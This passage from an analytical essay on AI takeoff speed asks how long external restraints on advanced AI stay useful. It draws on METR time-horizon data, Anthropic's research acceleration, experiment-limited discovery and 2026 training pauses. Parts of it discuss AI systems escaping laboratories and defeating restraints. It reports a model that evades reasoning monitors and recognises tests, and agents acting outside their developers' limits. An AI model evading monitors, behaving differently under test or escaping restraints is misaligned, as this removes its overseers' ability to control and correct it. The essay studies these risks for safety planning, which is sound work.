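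A laboratory can also use its spare computing power for safety research instead of faster progress. In Gan's scenario computing power quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If it also spends the year before it starts entirely on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%. But it then serves no customers for 30 months, which few companies could survive unless their rivals did the same.

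Rivals are a problem even if they agree to stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. If the country behind cheats from the start, it takes 12 months to catch up. If it begins cheating after a year, it takes 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it has more computing power by then. Inspectors who need ten months to discover the cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. These times come from an illustrative scenario, but the problem applies generally to agreements that freeze AI's ability while the supply of chips grows. The commenter who guessed that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable also thought it might be easier to slow chip factories than software, because the factories depend on a fragile supply chain across several countries. An agreement that also covered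 the factories would stop unused computing power from building up.

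## How fast AI has in fact progressed

The formula for the useful period needs a doubling time for AI's ability, and the best-known attempt to measure one is METR's time horizon.

### Time horizons

METR wanted to compare models as different as GPT-2, from 2019, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, which could write complex programs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude, so METR combined three sets of tasks. One contains 66 small steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another contains research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. METR put all the tasks on one scale by timing human experts, assuming that longer tasks are harder.

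METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*)

where *t* is how long the task takes a person and *h* is the model's time horizon. At *t* = *h* the chance is 50%. METR's own curve also allows for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With the simple version, an AI with a 16-hour horizon has an 80% chance at a four-hour task, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of less than ten minutes.

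The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, and estimates of its doubling time have fallen:

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time for four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 27 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 12 months |
| Later readings by others | Recent models | About 4 months | 8-fold | 16 months |

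The later readings come from sources including the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's 2025 paper had already mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence came from only six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*. For the January update, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the faster trend remained.

The time horizon of AI models has been growing faster. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, in less than four months between o1 and GPT-5, and about every three months after that.

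The time-horizon data don't show a jump of the kind AI Impacts counted, which had to be at least ten years ahead of the trend. Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. With horizons doubling every 207 days, that put Opus 4.6 about five months ahead of the trend. If external restraints stay useful for 16 months, five months would still be nearly a third of that time.

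Even the steeper slope is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. It is this wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper bound. The interval covers 3.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress at the 89-day rate, which is almost the whole gap between the danger threshold and the restraint limit in the earlier illustration. Timothy Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

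METR warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure values above 16 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, has already reached that limit. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). This is a problem for people who rely on restraints, because the measurements are least reliable for the strongest models, which are the most likely to be near the danger threshold.

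### The Epoch index and a sudden success

The research group Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score began rising faster in 2024 and has since risen by about 14 or 15 points a year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* equates about five points with one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. If that is right, the index implies a doubling roughly every four months, close to the rate shown by later measurements of the time horizon.

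The index shows no jump in 2026 either. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra's two-point lead over Fable equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

Astra's gains looked far more dramatic on another test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI systems into unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September Astra scored 62.7% with the test's neutral software and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the president of the foundation that runs the test called this "a meaningful step change".

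A score can rise sharply like this even if the skills behind it improve steadily. If a puzzle needs 20 correct steps in a row, an AI that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of these puzzles. At 95% per step it solves 36%, and at 98% it solves 67%. An AI's success rate at escaping from a laboratory could rise in the same way.

### Ability against restraints

Neither measure was designed to test whether an AI could defeat a restraint. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin reviews the differences METR lists between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, involve no other agents, and rarely involve scarce resources or serious consequences for mistakes. An AI trying to defeat a restraint would face people who react to it, and a single mistake might reveal the attempt. A 50% success rate would then be a poor basis for trying, and the length of task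 the AI could complete 99% of the time might matter more.

This suggests that the time horizon exaggerates the threat to a well-monitored restraint. But a model can also be stronger at a particular skill than its general score indicates. Astra has a record 170 points on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 on the one for software engineering, where Fable has 167. Software skill probably matters more than mathematical skill to the security of a laboratory's computers.

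Companies' own safety tests measure the relevant abilities more directly. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model. OpenAI judged that it met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's risk scheme. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. The restraint limit depends on these skills, but nobody has a scale for measuring how often they double. If models recognise tests more often, staff can also learn less from good behaviour in a test.

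### AI's part in AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, extrapolating from past doubling times will overestimate how long external restraints stay useful. Sarma and colleagues call this speed-up the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible jumps. They suggest that planners revise any assumption of slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who was leading, so the figure is rough. It also measures something different from the share in Sarma and colleagues' proposal. Still, that is a quick rise for six months.

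*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why AI's contribution to research could suddenly grow from minor to dominant. It estimates that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow the number of AI researchers of a given ability to grow 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4%. At those rates, AI that did 4% as much research as people one year would nearly match them the next. The paper predicts a smaller speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

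It is less clear how much faster AI research has become. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September it still reported no sustained twofold acceleration. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), however, the private version of the August report called it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than twofold, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

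In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration.

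METR published a more detailed study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day, 5 November. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Their main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

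METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called that figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This matters because Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested in May that Mythos's results might come from an unusually large increase in training compute.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict its estimate. If AI made half the work of developing a model 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the other half, development as a whole would be only 1.8 times as fast.

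METR's estimate could be too high because Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

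Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR says researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

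Whether recent AI progress looks like a single jump or a faster rate depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi concedes that the public models alone could fit one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks only a faster rate fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. If the acceleration is visible only with the unreleased models, governments and rival companies will notice it late, though the Anthropic staff in charge of restraints could notice it sooner.

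Naam gives the main evidence for slower progress. He used figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their staff use AI, and adjusted OpenAI's upwards because researchers sometimes set ambiguous or impossible tasks. AI could complete real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates from METR's chart and the Epoch index were 33 and 41 times as long. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay progress by only about 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted.

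He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's 80%, and the redactions make it hard to tell who is right. Naam's figures on task length are easier to reconcile with METR's, because AI that handles only short tasks reliably can still save researchers a lot of time, and METR found that Anthropic's staff mostly used AI as an assistant.

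In the earlier example, where AI doubles every four months, restraints of fixed strength last 16 months. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, they would last a little over eight months. Across METR's wider range, they would last about 12 months at 1.3 times the speed and about five at 3 times.

### Limits set by experiments

Faster thinking does not necessarily mean faster discovery, because somebody still has to test the ideas. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, builds a case against fast takeoff on this point. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates an agent that chooses which hypotheses to test. With probability *β*, its intelligence, it picks the best available one. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are worth testing. Its chance of picking a productive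 one is

*π* = *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

The table uses this equation to compare an ordinary agent, with *β* at 0.1, and a superintelligent one, with *β* at 0.9.

| Productive hypotheses | Ordinary agent succeeds | Superintelligent agent succeeds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 19% | 91% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 times |
| Almost none | 10% | 90% | 9 times |

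The superintelligent agent is never more than nine times as fast, however hard the problem, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1. In Luuk's simulations it was 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast. Each test also takes the same time whichever agent runs it. When tests took 100 times as long, as they might in a physical laboratory, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

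Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. If good ideas are easy to find, superintelligence adds little. If they are hard to find, it adds a lot, but the necessary tests may still take months or years.

However, the ceiling of nine depends on the numbers Luuk chose. If people's *β* were 0.001, the ceiling would be 900. Intelligence in the model also affects only which hypothesis an agent tests, but a clever scientist may design one experiment that replaces a hundred. Luuk says the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems and leaves out competition and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. So it illustrates how slow experiments could limit takeoff, but it can't be used to estimate by how much.

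Luuk also simulates mandatory approvals, a kind of external restraint. If a discovery takes an ordinary agent 90 days and a superintelligent one 10, the superintelligent agent is nine times as fast. A 40-day wait for approvals raises their times to 130 and 50 days, which cuts that advantage to 2.6 times. Luuk concludes that such delays hold back intelligent agents disproportionately. However, the wait adds the same 40 days for both agents, and the superintelligent one still finishes first.

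He accepts that the argument is weaker in purely digital fields, where an AI can run many tests quickly. This is a serious exception for restraints, because much of what might hold an AI in a laboratory is digital. AI research is also largely digital, although a training run can take months. His argument therefore applies more to what an AI could do after getting out. If it needed years of physical experiments to build a new weapon, the threshold at which its capabilities became a catastrophic danger might be higher. He also grants that an AI with enough knowledge and access could do harm by exploiting flaws in existing infrastructure, without discovering anything new.

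Luuk advises limiting what AI systems can do and know, not just how intelligent they are. He argues that in a fast takeoff nobody could reduce a running AI's intelligence as fast as the AI increased it, so containment would have to be in place beforehand. He thinks a takeoff slow enough for people to intervene is also slow enough for limits on access and knowledge to work.

### The predictions of 2008

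The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky offers another check, since both made predictions about AI well before any takeoff. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, reviewed the predictions that already had strong evidence for or against them. For each, it considered whose view made later events more surprising. The table states the predictions from Yudkowsky's side.

| Prediction | Who did better by 2023 |
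|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| AIs will find it hard to exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI will not help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| The right design matters more than accumulated human knowledge | Unclear |
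| A few deep insights separate AI from human level | Unclear |

The post concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. Its most important point for restraining AI concerns computing power. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from that year, or even from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human. But according to a comment on the post, the computing power used in a single training run grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while one measure of algorithmic efficiency improved 44-fold. If advanced AI needs a data centre, it can't grow unnoticed in a basement, and people who want to restrain it know which machines to watch.

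Commenters disputed several verdicts. One thought Yudkowsky had been right about sharing, because companies mostly train each new language model from scratch and rarely transfer what an older one has learned. Others replied that researchers had several ways to transfer it, though some work only if the models share their early training. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had been clearly more accurate about AI arriving early and about very general designs, and Hanson clearly more accurate about computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their products.

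The evidence since then is mixed too. The three leading models in Epoch's comparison come from two companies and are within four points of one another, or about three months of progress. That fits Hanson's expectation that no project would get far ahead. Anthropic's worry that its methods would help competitors also fits his view that improvements spread easily. But Anthropic decided to keep those methods secret and uses unreleased models to build better ones, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described. METR also found that AI's own contribution explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, rather than faster growth in computing power, which slightly supports Yudkowsky's view.

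None of this settles their main disagreement, because Yudkowsky allowed for years of ordinary progress before a foom.

Christiano's economic test has also not been settled yet. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived soon and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by that test. The people in charge of restraints would have had years to learn from weaker models, but probably without the widespread alarm he expected.

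### Speed as a choice

Developers affect the speed of progress too, and in 2026 some slowed down for safety reasons after AI agents had acted outside the limits their developers had set. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the end of that month. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training and much other work on its most capable models, and it later abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

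If AI capability doubles every four months, two weeks is about a ninth of a doubling. A two-week pause therefore hardly changes when restraints fail, but it can be long enough to fix a fault before it carries over to the next model.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a much larger slowdown. He wanted AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up, and hoped to gain "an extra year or two". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

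If restraints would otherwise stay useful for eight months, an extra year would more than double that period, provided the year came after AI had reached the danger threshold.

Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic did not slow down much on its own. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress in October, the month after his essay, was about twice as fast as before. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi reports is OpenAI's first public model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI increased its monitoring for the release, though Zvi doubts that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most.
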